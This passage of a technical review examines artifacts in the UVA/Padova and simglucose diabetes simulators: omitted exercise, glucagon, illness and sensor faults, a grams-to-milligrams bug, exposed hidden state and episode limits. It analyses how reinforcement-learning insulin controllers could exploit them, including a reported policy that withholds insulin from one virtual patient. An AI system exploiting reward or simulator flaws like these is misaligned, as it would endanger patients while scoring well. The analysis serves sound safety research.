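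Basal insulin also has a stronger effect at the higher sensitivity. The simulator's standard adult diet contains 180 grams of carbohydrate a day, which takes 11.3 units of insulin at the average ratio of 15.9 grams per unit. The remaining 31 or so units of the day's insulin are basal, about 1.3 units an hour. At rest, this basal insulin balances the liver's glucose output and keeps blood glucose steady. Over two hours at the higher sensitivity, 2.6 units of basal insulin have the effect of about 3.5, and the excess lowers glucose by another 34 mg/dL.

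| Situation | Correction (units) | Final glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| At rest | 2.5 | 120 |
| Exercise, counting the correction only | 2.5 | 87 |
| Exercise, counting two hours of basal insulin as well | 2.5 | 53 |
| Exercise, with correction and basal insulin both cut by a quarter | 1.9 | 120 |
| Exercise, with a correction aimed at 139 and full basal insulin | 2.0 | 78 |

A glucose of 53 is well into hypoglycemia. The calculation probably overstates the fall, because the liver releases more glucose and the tissues take up less as glucose drops. A closed-loop controller would also reduce basal delivery once it detected the fall, though it could not remove the 2.5 units already delivered. But the example leaves out two effects that would lower glucose further, the uptake caused by muscle contraction and the increased insulin sensitivity that fades over the four hours after exercise.

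The last row of the table shows that the danger also depends on the reward. The Magni risk is lowest at about 139 mg/dL, so a policy trained on it is rewarded for aiming above 120. That higher target would leave this patient at 78, which is low but still in range. A reward with a lower target would remove that protection, even if the simulator stayed the same.

The equations also affect how a researcher should add exercise to the simulator. *V*ₓ multiplies *X*, which is zero when plasma insulin is at its basal level, so raising *V*ₓ alone strengthens the correction dose but leaves the effect of basal insulin unchanged. Raising *k*₃ strengthens the effect of basal insulin too, because *k*₃ multiplies a signal that includes it. A test that changed only *V*ₓ would give a result closer to 87 than to 53, and could make a risky policy look safe.

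### Breakfast and the hours before dawn

Insulin sensitivity also changes over an ordinary day. *Circadian variability of insulin sensitivity*, by Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, reports a study that gave 20 people with type 1 diabetes the same meal at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Sensitivity was lower on average at breakfast, but the difference was not statistically significant in this small group. No single daily pattern fit everyone. In his thesis, Visentin sorted them into seven patterns and assigned each virtual patient to one.

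The dawn phenomenon is a separate daily change, caused by the liver releasing more glucose in the early morning. Kovatchev and colleagues said they lacked the quantitative knowledge to make insulin sensitivity and the other parameters vary during the day, although the equations could in principle allow it.

As a result, the same meal and dose produce the same glucose curve at any time of day in the 2008 and 2013 versions, as *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out. Such a simulator rewards using one dosing rule for all meals. In a person who is less sensitive to insulin in the morning, a rule fitted to the day's average would give too little insulin at breakfast and too much later in the day.

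The missing dawn rise could cause a different error in a controller that infers meals from glucose. In the 2008 model, if the basal rate is right, a sustained rise nearly always means that the patient has eaten, so the controller earns reward by giving a meal-sized dose. In a real patient, a rise at five in the morning may come from glucose released by the liver, with no incoming carbohydrate to offset the dose. A dawn rise is usually slower than the rise after a meal, so a policy might tell them apart, but its training would not have required it to.

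Some researchers still choose the simpler physiology. In *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies*, Olçomendy, Cassany and colleagues (2022) used a commercial release based on the 2013 equations. They acknowledged that constant insulin sensitivity could make their multi-meal simulations less meaningful, but kept it constant because they did not want to alter the model that the FDA had accepted.

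In the 2017 version, a controller benefits less from treating every hour alike, because insulin sensitivity varies over the day. *In silico design and validation of a time-varying PID controller* describes the simulator's standard set-up, in which each virtual patient's sensitivity follows a smooth daily curve through set values at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Every day the simulator multiplies those values by random numbers with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so they stay within 40 percent of normal about 95 percent of the time.

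This variation also partly prepares a policy for exercise. About one random draw in twenty raises sensitivity by at least 33 percent, which is the increase from exercise in the worked example. Training on the 2017 version would therefore include some days when a normal dose is too strong, but no sudden mid-afternoon changes in sensitivity and no glucose uptake that continues regardless of insulin.

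### Low glucose and the hormones that oppose it

When glucose falls too far, a healthy pancreas releases glucagon, which makes the liver release glucose. Adrenaline and other hormones also help raise glucose. In type 1 diabetes the glucagon response weakens over the years, and people with long-standing diabetes may have little of it left.

The 2008 version has no glucagon. Its simulated liver releases more glucose as glucose levels fall, through the term *k*₂*G*ₚ, but no hormone increases that release further. This makes simulated lows harder to recover from than many real ones.

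The same version also has an error in the opposite direction. In experiments on people with type 1 diabetes, insulin lowered glucose more strongly once glucose was low. The 2008 uptake equation omits this effect, so it underestimates any further fall.

Dalla Man and colleagues corrected both in the 2013 version. The uptake equation became

*U* = [*V*₀ + *V*ₓ*X* × (1 + *r* × risk)] × *G*ₜ ÷ (*K* + *G*ₜ)

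The risk term is zero while glucose is at or above the patient's basal level, about 120 mg/dL on average. It grows as glucose falls and stops growing at 60. The constant *r* sets how much it strengthens insulin. The liver equation gained a term for glucagon:

*L* = *k*₁ − *k*₂*G*ₚ − *k*₃*X*ₗ + ξ*X*ₕ

*X*ₕ is the delayed action of glucagon above its basal level, and ξ is the liver's response to it. Modeling the pancreas and injected glucagon required more equations, which raised the number of state variables from 13 to 18.

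The developers tested the idea of stronger insulin action on data from 32 people with type 1 diabetes, whose glucose they had lowered by 1 mg/dL a minute to 50 mg/dL. The measurements could not separate glucose uptake from the liver's glucose output, so the developers used a simpler model that combines the two. They fitted it to the readings above 60 mg/dL and used it to predict the rest. Measured glucose stayed higher than predicted. The developers had expected this and attributed the difference to the body's hormonal defence against low glucose, which the simpler model leaves out.

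*A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports that the 2008 simulator underestimated hypoglycemia, which led to the 2013 changes. So although the 2008 virtual patients lack a hormonal defence against low glucose, they appear to become hypoglycemic less readily than real people do. A policy trained on the 2008 version, or on simglucose, could earn reward by keeping glucose close to 70 mg/dL, where a small excess of insulin does less harm in the simulator than it would in a real person.

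The 2013 correction could also allow a policy to dose more aggressively, if glucagon reliably raises the virtual patient's glucose after a slight overdose. Two features of the model limit this. Glucagon release weakens the longer the virtual patient has had diabetes, and the part driven by low glucose is divided by the plasma insulin level plus one. Tripling plasma insulin from 100 to 300 pmol/L cuts that part to about a third, so glucagon offers the least protection after a large overdose.

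It is uncertain how closely the simulated glucagon rescue resembles a real one. Real glucagon release almost certainly depends on insulin inside the pancreas, but the developers could not model this, so they used plasma insulin instead. They also acknowledged that studies disagree about how quickly people with type 1 diabetes lose their glucagon response. A policy that relied on the rescue would be most dangerous for patients who have lost that response.

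### Illness, stress and the menstrual cycle

During an infection, the body releases hormones such as cortisol and adrenaline that raise the liver's glucose output and weaken insulin's effect. Psychological stress can do the same. Many women need more insulin in the days before a period and less once it begins. These changes can last for days, much longer than a correction dose acts.

The 2008 and 2013 versions have no state variable for any of them. A researcher could imitate illness by lowering *V*ₓ and *k*₃, but without such changes a virtual patient has the same insulin sensitivity on day 30 as on day 1. The 2017 version varies the parameters randomly from day to day, but independent daily draws would not produce a week of insulin resistance followed by a return to normal.

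A simulator like this rewards a policy for settling on one estimate of the patient's needs. That policy would give too little insulin to a person with a fever. The risk of overdosing comes during recovery, when a controller that has gradually increased its doses has to reduce them again. A policy trained on patients whose needs don't change has never had to reverse such an increase.

*Multivariate learning framework for long‐term adaptation in the artificial pancreas* added illness to the UVA/Padova simulator by hand. A healthy virtual patient had a 5 percent chance of falling sick, for up to five days in a row. Sickness was equally likely to increase the parameters for insulin sensitivity and the dawn phenomenon by 50 percent or decrease them by 100 percent. Read literally, a 100 percent decrease would remove insulin's effect, so these figures work better as a stress test than as a description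 of ordinary illness.

### Fat, protein and changing absorption

Fat slows stomach emptying and can make insulin less effective for hours. Protein can raise glucose slowly, well after the carbohydrate in the same meal does. After a pizza, glucose may therefore rise late and stay high into the night.

The model represents a meal only as grams of carbohydrate, and the virtual patient's absorption constants never change, so sixty grams from pizza and sixty from white bread produce the same absorption curve.

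Visentin's thesis gives evidence that fixed absorption is too simple even for standard meals. He fitted the model to data from 47 people with type 1 diabetes, each observed in three 23-hour sessions with a dinner, a breakfast and a lunch. To describe their glucose well, he had to let both absorption and insulin sensitivity vary from meal to meal. Absorption was significantly faster at breakfast than at lunch or dinner. The study did not separate the effects of fat or protein, so it supports only variable absorption in general.

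A simulator with fixed meal absorption rewards a policy for giving most of the insulin early, timed to that one absorption curve. After a fatty meal, that dose could act before the glucose arrives and cause low blood glucose. The late rise in the controller's glucose readings would then resemble a new meal. If the controller gave another large dose while the fat was still slowing absorption, the error could repeat.

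### Failing infusion sets

A pump delivers insulin through an infusion set, a thin tube that ends under the skin. The tube can kink, clog, leak or come loose. The pump may then record a dose that never reached the body.

In the equations, the commanded infusion goes directly into the first pool of insulin under the skin, so every unit in the dose history reaches the patient. Kovatchev and colleagues did simulate a pump fault, but it delivered too much insulin, and none was lost.

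The simulator therefore rewards a controller for relying completely on the dose history. This usually helps, because a controller can use recent doses to estimate how much insulin has yet to act. If the infusion set is blocked, however, such a controller would hold back insulin while glucose rises, because it would count doses that never reached the patient. A policy that responds mainly to high glucose would instead keep ordering insulin, and the patient could receive several large doses close together if the set leaked only partly or began to work again.

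### Omissions that teach caution

The lack of rescue carbohydrate, the snack people usually eat when their glucose is low, is the clearest way a simulator is harsher than real life. In the average virtual adult, 15 grams of carbohydrate raise glucose by about 38 mg/dL, which offsets about 0.9 units of insulin. That snack would bring the exercising patient in the worked example from 53 to about 91 mg/dL.

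Without such snacks, a mild low in the simulator can continue until it becomes severe, and a fatal low brings a further penalty. This rewards a policy for keeping glucose higher than necessary, especially overnight. A real person would then spend more hours above range and suffer more long-term damage, which is easier to overlook in a short trial than the harm from an overdose. Adding snacks to the simulator could create a different problem, because a policy could learn to overdose and let the patient's snacks correct the low.

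In the 2008 equations, constant insulin sensitivity, the lack of exercise and weak insulin action at low glucose favour larger doses, while the absence of glucagon and rescue carbohydrate favours smaller ones. The equations alone cannot show which effect is stronger in a trained policy, or whether any policy has learned to give larger or smaller doses because of these features.

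## Evidence from the code: meals, sensors and episode rules in simglucose

Around the 2008 UVA/Padova equations, simglucose adds a simulated sensor that gives the policy its readings, a scenario generator that supplies meals, and a rule that ends a training episode when glucose crosses a limit. Xie wrote these parts and other researchers often change them, so they can add artifacts that the equations do not have. The code and its documentation can show that a policy has an opportunity to exploit an artifact, but not that any policy has done so.

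### Not the program the FDA accepted

Papers often treat simglucose as if the FDA had accepted it. *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Basu, Kondrup and colleagues, AAAI 2026) calls it "FDA-approved" and states that the simulator's results may count as equivalent to animal studies. The paper cites FDA guidance from 2012, which accepts computer models in place of animal trials if the models capture such things as sensor and pump performance. The guidance does not establish that simglucose meets that condition.

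The same confusion appears in other papers. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) cites Xie's program as the approved substitute for animal testing, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) describes simglucose as a joint effort of the two universities.

The FDA accepted only the universities' own program. Siket, Tóth and colleagues (2023) write in *An application programming interface for the widely used academic version* that Xie's rewrite "requires further validation", and that even good test results could hardly guarantee a perfect match in every parameter and in the model's structure. They instead left the original in Matlab and wrote a Python interface that passes it meals and doses. In six test scenarios, the interface and the original gave identical glucose values at every time point.

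Researchers can also check an altered simulator against the original. *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* did this for a real-time version, using 30 virtual patients with three meal scenarios each. The typical difference was about 0.4 mg/dL in adults and 0.6 mg/dL in children. Xie's documentation contains no such comparison.

### Versions and private copies

Xie's simglucose release 0.2.11 made up 94 percent of the package's downloads over one three-month period, compared with 0.7 percent for the older 0.2.2. But downloads include automated software tests, and a research project can keep an old copy for years. The code for *G2P2C*, a learned glucose controller, includes its own copy of 0.2.2. Another research project, *offline glucose*, installs a separate copy of simglucose that one researcher maintains.

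The GitHub code, which Xie was still updating in April 2025, can also be newer than the packaged release. Corrections to it don't automatically reach the private copies, so two studies that both cite "simglucose" may have used different virtual patients.

### Grams added to milligrams

A GitHub user, manueich, in *Units in the Meal Absoption Model*, found a fault in how simglucose calculated the speed at which the stomach empties. In the 2008 model that speed is

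*k* = *k*min + ½(*k*max − *k*min) × {tanh[α(*Q* − *bD*)] − tanh[β(*Q* − *cD*)] + 2}

*Q* is the food now in the stomach, and *D* is the total that was there after the last meal. The function tanh runs smoothly from −1 to 1. The fractions *b* and *c* mark where emptying slows and speeds up again, and α and β set how sharply the rate changes.

*Q* is in milligrams, but the program calculated *D* by adding leftover food in milligrams to the new meal in grams. For a 60-gram meal on an empty stomach, *D* was 60 instead of 60,000. *Q* was then far above both *bD* and *cD*, so both tanh terms equalled 1 and cancelled, leaving *k* = *k*max. The virtual stomach emptied at its fastest rate until almost nothing was left, without the slow middle phase the model is supposed to have. If food remained from an earlier meal, *D* was closer to its proper value and the distortion was smaller.

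To test this, manueich put published parameters for a healthy person into the program and compared the rate at which meal glucose reached the blood with the published curve. The shape matched much better once the meal was in milligrams. The heights of the curves could not be compared fairly because manueich had to assume a body weight.

Xie replied on May 25, 2022, agreeing that this was a bug and promising a fix. The issue is now closed, but Xie does not mention the correction in the release notes, which run to August 2023. Anyone using simglucose can check their copy by looking for the step that multiplies the meal by 1,000 before adding it.

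In a copy with the bug, meal glucose arrives too soon, and a policy can gain reward by giving more insulin early. In the correct model, some of that insulin would act while food was still in the stomach, and glucose could fall too low. Running the same policy in both versions would be one of the easiest artifact-removal tests, since they differ by a single conversion, but no study appears to have published one.

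Good scores would not rule out such a bug. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) examined the dosing algorithm of Trio, an open-source insulin-delivery system, during its translation into another programming language. The original algorithm had bugs that could add up to different insulin doses, yet it still achieved high time in range in simglucose. Those bugs were in the controller, not the simulator.

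### Meals without mistakes

A researcher can let simglucose generate meals at random or give it a list of times and sizes. Xie's example list has 45 grams of carbohydrate at 7:00, 70 at noon, 15 at 16:00, 80 at 18:00 and 10 at 23:00. Another example, for setting up reinforcement learning, schedules one 20-gram meal an hour after the start. A researcher who copied that example unchanged would train a policy on a patient who eats only that small meal.

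The virtual patient eats at a fixed speed. It is 5 grams of carbohydrate a minute, according to *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control for Networked Artificial Pancreas* (Ikemoto, Maruyama and Hashimoto, 2026), so a 60-gram meal takes 12 minutes.

The random generator varies what the patient eats but doesn't simulate errors in reporting it. A controller that receives meal information gets the exact number of grams at the right time. Real people miscount carbohydrate, forget to announce meals or announce them late. Vettoretti's thesis on simulating diabetes treatment includes a model of patient behaviour with such mistakes, but simglucose users have to add something similar themselves.

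Those mistakes can be large. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which used a different simulator, DMMS.R, allowed for people underestimating a meal's carbohydrate by up to 70 percent or overestimating it by up to 110 percent. At the upper extreme, a person would count a 60-gram meal as 126 grams. The average virtual adult, who needs a unit of insulin for every 15.9 grams, would then take about 4 units too many, enough to lower glucose by around 165 mg/dL.

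Perfect meal reports help basal-bolus dosing the most, because its meal doses depend entirely on them. Fox and colleagues' main controller receives no meal information, so reporting errors would worsen the basal-bolus baseline but not this controller. Simglucose may therefore understate the advantage of learned controllers that work without meal reports. The learned controller in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (2020) does receive meal information, so the same errors could harm it too.

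### How simglucose produces sensor noise

Simglucose uses a noise model that two of the UVA/Padova simulator's developers published in 2008. For every 15 minutes of simulated time, the model draws a random number *v* from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It mixes this number with the previous result:

*e*ₙ = 0.7 × (*e*ₙ₋₁ + *v*ₙ)

It then converts the result into an error in mg/dL:

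error = −5.47 + 15.96 × sinh[(*e*ₙ + 0.5444) ÷ 1.6898]

The sinh function stretches large values, so big errors are more common than in a bell curve. The program draws a smooth curve through the 15-minute errors to get an error for each sensor reading, then adds that error to the glucose level at the sensor site. Ikemoto and colleagues, who used simglucose in 2026, also describe its noise as correlated in time and non-Gaussian.

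With these constants, about 95 percent of readings are between 20 mg/dL too low and 27 mg/dL too high. The correlation between values of *e* is 0.7 when they are 15 minutes apart and 0.24 when they are an hour apart. A policy can therefore get several misleading readings in a row, but the errors largely cancel out over a day.

Two settings control the noise. The sensor profile, such as the "Dexcom" profile in Xie's examples, determines how often the sensor gives a reading and the range of values it can show. The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, which lets researchers repeat an experiment exactly. But if every training episode used the same seed, the same errors would repeat and a policy could learn to anticipate them. Xie's release notes for March 10, 2021 list fixes to "some random seed issues" without describing them, so it is unclear whether earlier studies accidentally repeated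 their noise or meals.

### What real sensors add

The noise model leaves out several faults of real sensors. *Development of an Error Model for a Factory-Calibrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensor* separates the Dexcom G6's error into the delay between blood and tissue glucose, random noise, and calibration error, which can change as the sensor's sensitivity changes. *Modeling the Error of the Medtronic Paradigm Veo Enlite Glucose Sensor* also includes drift and calibration error.

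Calibration error matters because it can last much longer than simglucose's noise. If a sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high all day, a PID controller aiming for 120 will hold the patient's true glucose near 100. A policy trained only on errors that soon fade gets no reward for keeping a safety margin against lasting ones.

When someone sleeps on the sensor, the pressure can make the reading fall although blood glucose has not changed. The reading recovers once the person moves. Suppose it climbs from 60 back to 120 mg/dL in 20 minutes, or 3 mg/dL a minute. A controller that infers meals from glucose could mistake this for a meal, as it could with the dawn rise, and give a dose that causes a real low. The Dexcom G6 model also leaves out these false lows and lost connections, and its paper lists both as future work.

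Real sensors also give no readings while they warm up after insertion, and they can lose their signal later. *Simulating realistic continuous glucose monitor time series* learned the patterns of missing data and error from four sets of patient records, then added them to simulated glucose. Forecasting programs performed more like they did on real data when the simulated data had these patterns than when it had random deletions and Gaussian noise. This suggests that deleting readings at random doesn't reproduce real gaps, though the study tested forecasting and not insulin dosing.

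Better noise models are hard to find. The Dexcom G6 was the only sensor on the market with a public statistical model of its noise, according to *Bayesian denoising algorithm dealing with colored, non-stationary noise in continuous glucose monitoring*. The model in simglucose describes sensors from the 2000s, whose random errors were probably larger than those of current devices. Simglucose may therefore overstate random noise while understating faults.

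### Reading the patient's hidden state

Since September 2018, simglucose has also given controllers the virtual patient's complete state, as `info['patient_state']`. *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) lists its contents, which include the food in the stomach and the insulin still under the skin, neither of which a real device can measure. A controller with this information could respond to a meal before glucose rose and account for exactly how much insulin had yet to act.

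Standard reinforcement-learning code trains on the observation, which holds only the CGM reading, and ignores the extra information. The policy would receive the hidden state only if a researcher connected the two, deliberately or by mistake. *DiabAgent* (2026) describes a newer simulator, DiabetSim, that enforces this separation. Its controller receives device readings and reports of events, and only the evaluator receives the true glucose, which it uses for scoring.

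True glucose can still influence training through the reward. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* reports that the reward usually depends on true glucose, while the policy receives only noisy readings. The reading might be 80 mg/dL when true glucose falls below 70 and ends the episode, which would make the penalty look random. Giving the policy true glucose did not improve training in that study, so noise was not the only obstacle.

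### Where an episode stops

Studies report different glucose limits for ending an episode. Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023) write in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* that the original simglucose started every episode at 150 mg/dL and ended it if glucose fell below 70 or rose above 350. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) used much wider limits in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*.

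| Study | Stops below (mg/dL) | Stops above (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Basu, Legault and colleagues, original program | 70 | 350 |
| Basu, Legault and colleagues, after their changes | 70 | 200 |
| *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* | 20 | 600 |
| Frost and colleagues; Ikemoto and colleagues | 10 | 600 |
| Fox and colleagues; *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* | 10 | 1,000 |

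Xie's release notes list no change to the limits. The limits of 10 and 600 in the 2026 papers could come from a later version of the code or from the researchers' own settings.

The lower limit determines how much hypoglycemia a policy encounters. If episodes stop at 70, the policy never has to act at a glucose of 60, so it can't learn to recover from it or exploit the 2008 equations' weak insulin action at low glucose. A limit of 10 exposes the policy to dangerous lows, but the equations are least reliable in that range.

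Basu, Legault and colleagues also simplified the program by removing the sensor noise, so that the CGM reading equalled the simulated glucose, and by replacing continuous doses of up to 30 units with whole-number doses from 0 to 5. They trained on a single virtual patient, adult#009, and started each episode between 150 and 195 mg/dL. If glucose rises by 1 mg/dL a minute from 195, the episode ends in about five minutes, before any insulin can act.

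They made these changes to keep the experiments simple, and were open about them. They were testing a way of giving the policy information about how much insulin from earlier doses was still active, and an easy task may be enough for that. But a 2024 paper by other researchers, *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reused the modified simulator with the same patient, starting range and limits.

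Basu, Kondrup and colleagues also kept the limits of 70 and 200, and their results show how much such a rule can affect a comparison. In episodes with one virtual adult, the learned policy kept the patient within the limits for an average of 45.6 nine-minute steps, or just under seven hours. Basal-bolus and PID each averaged about 23 steps, or about three and a half hours.

An ordinary meal can temporarily push glucose above 200 mg/dL. If glucose reaches 201 after lunch under basal-bolus dosing, this rule ends the episode there, even if the controller would have brought it back to 120 by mid-afternoon. The basal-bolus controller also used dosing settings from a different virtual patient, while the PID controller was tuned to the correct one. Rerunning all three controllers with glucose limits of 10 and 600 mg/dL and the correct basal-bolus settings would show how much of the learned policy's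 advantage remains over a full day.

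## Experiments that vary meals, sensor errors and random seeds

Researchers have to vary the simulator's meals, sensor errors and random seeds to find out whether a trained policy depends on them. Fox and colleagues ran several such experiments in 2020. Later studies have also tested policies with wrong boluses, false sensor readings and unfamiliar meals, mostly one at a time.

### A controller that has to infer the meals

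Fox and colleagues trained a separate network for each of simglucose's 30 virtual patients using soft actor-critic, a method that adds a small bonus for varied doses to the reward. Training took 300 rounds of 20 simulated days, or about 16 simulated years per patient. In testing, they removed the randomness from dosing and used the policy's central dose.

A random generator produced the meals that the policy had to infer. It estimates a patient's daily carbohydrate intake from weight, height and age, and divides it among up to six meals. The last column of the table applies the generator's formulas to a 40-year-old who weighs 70 kg and is 175 cm tall.

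| Meal | Chance of occurring | Average time | Standard deviation | Allowed window | Average carbohydrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 95% | 7:00 | 1 hour | 5:00–9:00 | 55 g |
| Morning snack | 30% | 9:30 | 30 minutes | 9:00–10:00 | 8 g |
| Lunch | 95% | 12:00 | 1 hour | 10:00–14:00 | 65 g |
| Afternoon snack | 30% | 15:00 | 30 minutes | 14:00–16:00 | 8 g |
| Dinner | 95% | 18:00 | 1 hour | 16:00–20:00 | 78 g |
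| Evening snack | 30% | 21:30 | 30 minutes | 20:00–23:00 | 8 g |

Meal sizes vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 15 percent. About one day in seven lacks at least one main meal, and nobody eats between 23:00 and 5:00. This is still more varied than in two earlier closed-loop studies, which, according to Fox and colleagues, used a fixed meal routine for both training and testing.

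### Where the advantage came from

Each controller was tested on 3,000 days per patient, with new meals and sensor errors. The figures are medians, except in the last column, which gives the share of ten-day runs in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL.

| Controller | Information about meals | Risk | In range (%) | Below 70 (%) | Above 180 (%) | Failed runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | None | 8.86 | 71.7 | 2.0 | 24.7 | 0.12 |
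| Learned policy | None | 6.50 | 72.7 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 0.07 |
| Basal-bolus | Exact | 8.34 | 71.1 | 2.6 | 23.9 | 0.26 |
| PID with meal boluses | Exact | 8.31 | 76.5 | 3.2 | 18.7 | 0.00 |
| Learned policy with meal boluses | Exact | 4.24 | 77.1 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 0.00 |
| Learned policy that sees the hidden state | Food already in the gut | 3.58 | 78.8 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 0.01 |

Without meal information, the learned policy's Magni risk was a quarter lower than PID's, but its time in range was only one percentage point higher. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for about 18 fewer minutes a day and above 180 mg/dL for about 21 more, an exchange that lowers the Magni risk.

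The learned policy's advantage over PID therefore comes largely from the low glucose range, where the 2008 equations understate insulin's effect. A better model might not remove that advantage, because PID spends more time in that range and stronger insulin action there could worsen PID's results more than the learned policy's.

In the bottom rows, giving the learned policy access to the hidden state lowered its risk from 6.50 to 3.58. Adding automatic meal boluses instead lowered it to 4.24, more than three-quarters of that reduction. In this simulator, uncertainty about food seems to matter much more than sensor noise, so the meal generator is an obvious place to look for artifacts.

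The policy dealt with the uncertainty by dosing aggressively once it detected a meal. Its insulin delivery peaked about 30 minutes after a meal, compared with 60 minutes for PID. It gave 54.7 percent of the day's insulin in the hour after meals, compared with 48.5 percent for basal-bolus dosing, even though basal-bolus dosing had advance notice of each meal. This strategy relies on rises in glucose being caused by food. In a person, the dawn phenomenon or the rebound from a false sensor low could produce a similar rise, but Fox and colleagues tested neither.

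### The patient who received no insulin

Fox and colleagues repeatedly found that the policy learned to give no insulin to one virtual patient, adolescent#002. They explain that every other virtual patient needs insulin to stay below 1,000 mg/dL, the upper limit that triggers the penalty for ending an episode, but adolescent#002 can go ten days without insulin and not reach it. Early in training, the policy incurred this huge penalty only when it gave insulin, which sometimes caused a fatal low. It therefore stopped dosing and then stopped exploring, and the patient's glucose was above 180 mg/dL 97 percent of the time.

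A real adolescent with type 1 diabetes could not survive long without insulin. The body would break down fat and release acidic ketones, which can kill within days, often at a glucose level well below 1,000 mg/dL. None of the simulator's 13 state variables represents ketones. If the virtual patient could die of ketoacidosis, withholding insulin would bring the same penalty as an overdose.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to tracing a learned dosing habit to a feature of the virtual patient. But it does not fit the definition of simulator exploitation well, because the habit earned a poor score. A policy that began with a network trained on another adolescent left the same patient above range only 39.2 percent of the time. Training got stuck on withholding insulin, partly because of the artifact. The problem would be obvious to anyone looking at the glucose trace.

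### Regular and irregular meals

Fox and colleagues expected a predictable routine to help a learned policy more than it would help PID. Fox and Wiens (2019) had already reported a preliminary result of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Control*. In one patient with hidden behaviour patterns, a learned controller reached a risk of 9.26, compared with 11.80 for the baseline.

The researchers ran the fuller test on one virtual adult. They removed snacks and gave the adult the same three meals every day. They varied only the standard deviation of the meal times, setting it to 10 hours, 1 hour and 0.1 hours (six minutes). The table gives the mean risk at the two extremes. Lower risk is better, so the learned policy's advantage is PID's risk minus the policy's risk.

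| Standard deviation of meal times | PID | Learned policy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 9.65 | 8.40 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 hours | 8.54 | 6.42 | 2.12 |

If fixed meal times are treated as a simulator artifact, the learned policy's advantage over PID depended partly on that artifact. Making meal times irregular reduced the advantage from 2.12 points to 1.25, a drop of about 41 percent, so most of it did not depend on regular timing. The experiment tested only one virtual adult, who ate the same amounts every day.

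The "10 hours" may also overstate how irregular the meals were. The generator confines each main meal to a four-hour window, and Fox and colleagues don't mention lifting that limit. If it stayed in place, breakfast times would have been spread almost evenly between 5:00 and 9:00, with an actual standard deviation of about 70 minutes. People who work night shifts or often skip breakfast have far less predictable meals.

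The policy had no clock, so it could infer meal times only from its four-hour history. Anticipating lunch was plausible. At noon the history reached back to 8:00 and included much of the response to a 7:00 breakfast, so the policy could have learned that another meal follows about five hours after the last one. Anticipating an 18:00 dinner was difficult because the history included only the end of the response to lunch. Anticipating breakfast was almost impossible because the history covered a night without meals, and 3:00 would have looked much like 7:00.

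The policy could have improved without learning the meal routine. When meal times vary less, two meals rarely fall close together, and Fox and colleagues think this is why PID improved too. A glucose rise that doesn't overlap with the previous meal is easier to recognize, and a policy that responds quickly to recognized meals may gain more from that than PID does. A plot of insulin in the hour before each meal would help to separate the explanations, but the published plot starts at the meal. If the policy had learned the routine, doses should increase before lunch but not before breakfast.

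Fox and colleagues also don't make clear whether they retrained the policy for each schedule. They write that they "evaluated" both controllers on the three versions, but they describe the outcome as adaptation, which suggests retraining. If they did retrain, every policy was tested on the kind of schedule it had learned, so the experiment measured the benefit of a routine but not the harm from breaking it. If they used one policy throughout, its larger advantage on punctual meals can't be the result of learning from those meals.

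### Training on one schedule and testing on another

The more informative experiment would train one policy on punctual meals and another on irregular meals, then test both on both schedules, alongside a PID controller tuned for each schedule. If the policy trained on punctual meals did worse than PID on irregular meals and still gave insulin at the old mealtimes, the experiment would show that the policy had learned to rely on the simulator's punctual meals. No study of a reinforcement-learning insulin controller appears to have done this.

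In *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas*, Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on one random distribution of meals and tested it on another, with later eating and more carbohydrate. The experiment comes close to testing reinforcement learning, but the network learned by copying model predictive control rather than from reward. Model predictive control forecasts glucose with a model of the patient and chooses the doses with the best forecast. During training, the model predictive controller had access to the virtual patient's full state.

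| Virtual patient in the test | In range, familiar meals (%) | In range, new meals (%) | Time low, familiar meals (%) | Time low, new meals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 91.73 | 91.41 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Same patient, with parameters that vary over time | 91.73 | 90.77 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Varied group of patients | 85.57 | 85.92 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The new meals barely changed time in range. Time below 70 mg/dL fell in the varied group and rose in the other two cases, but the larger increase was only from under a minute to about ten minutes a day.

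These results are reassuring about meal size, but they provide little evidence about whether controllers rely on regular meal times. The network received the true carbohydrate intake 150 minutes ahead of time, in both training and testing, so it had no reason to learn when meals usually happen. Performance could drop much more under the same change if a policy had to predict meals. Chen and colleagues also used a different virtual patient, the Hovorka model, which has 14 state variables.

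Another mismatch arises when patients stop announcing their meals. Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, tested a learned policy on virtual patients who declared no meals, so they received no meal boluses and the policy's estimate of carbohydrate still being absorbed stayed at zero. The learned policy did significantly better than the policy that had produced its training data. The comparison is fair because both controllers lost the same information, but it does not test changed mealtimes.

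### How narrow the training schedules are

The missing experiment matters because many simulated routines are more regular than the one Fox and colleagues used. *Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*, a study of reward functions in a Hovorka-model patient, schedules meals at 8:00, 12:00, 18:00 and 22:00 and moves each by at most 30 minutes. The patient never skips a meal or eats between 22:30 and 7:30. The test days are generated the same way, so they can't show how the controller would perform if the patient's routine changed.

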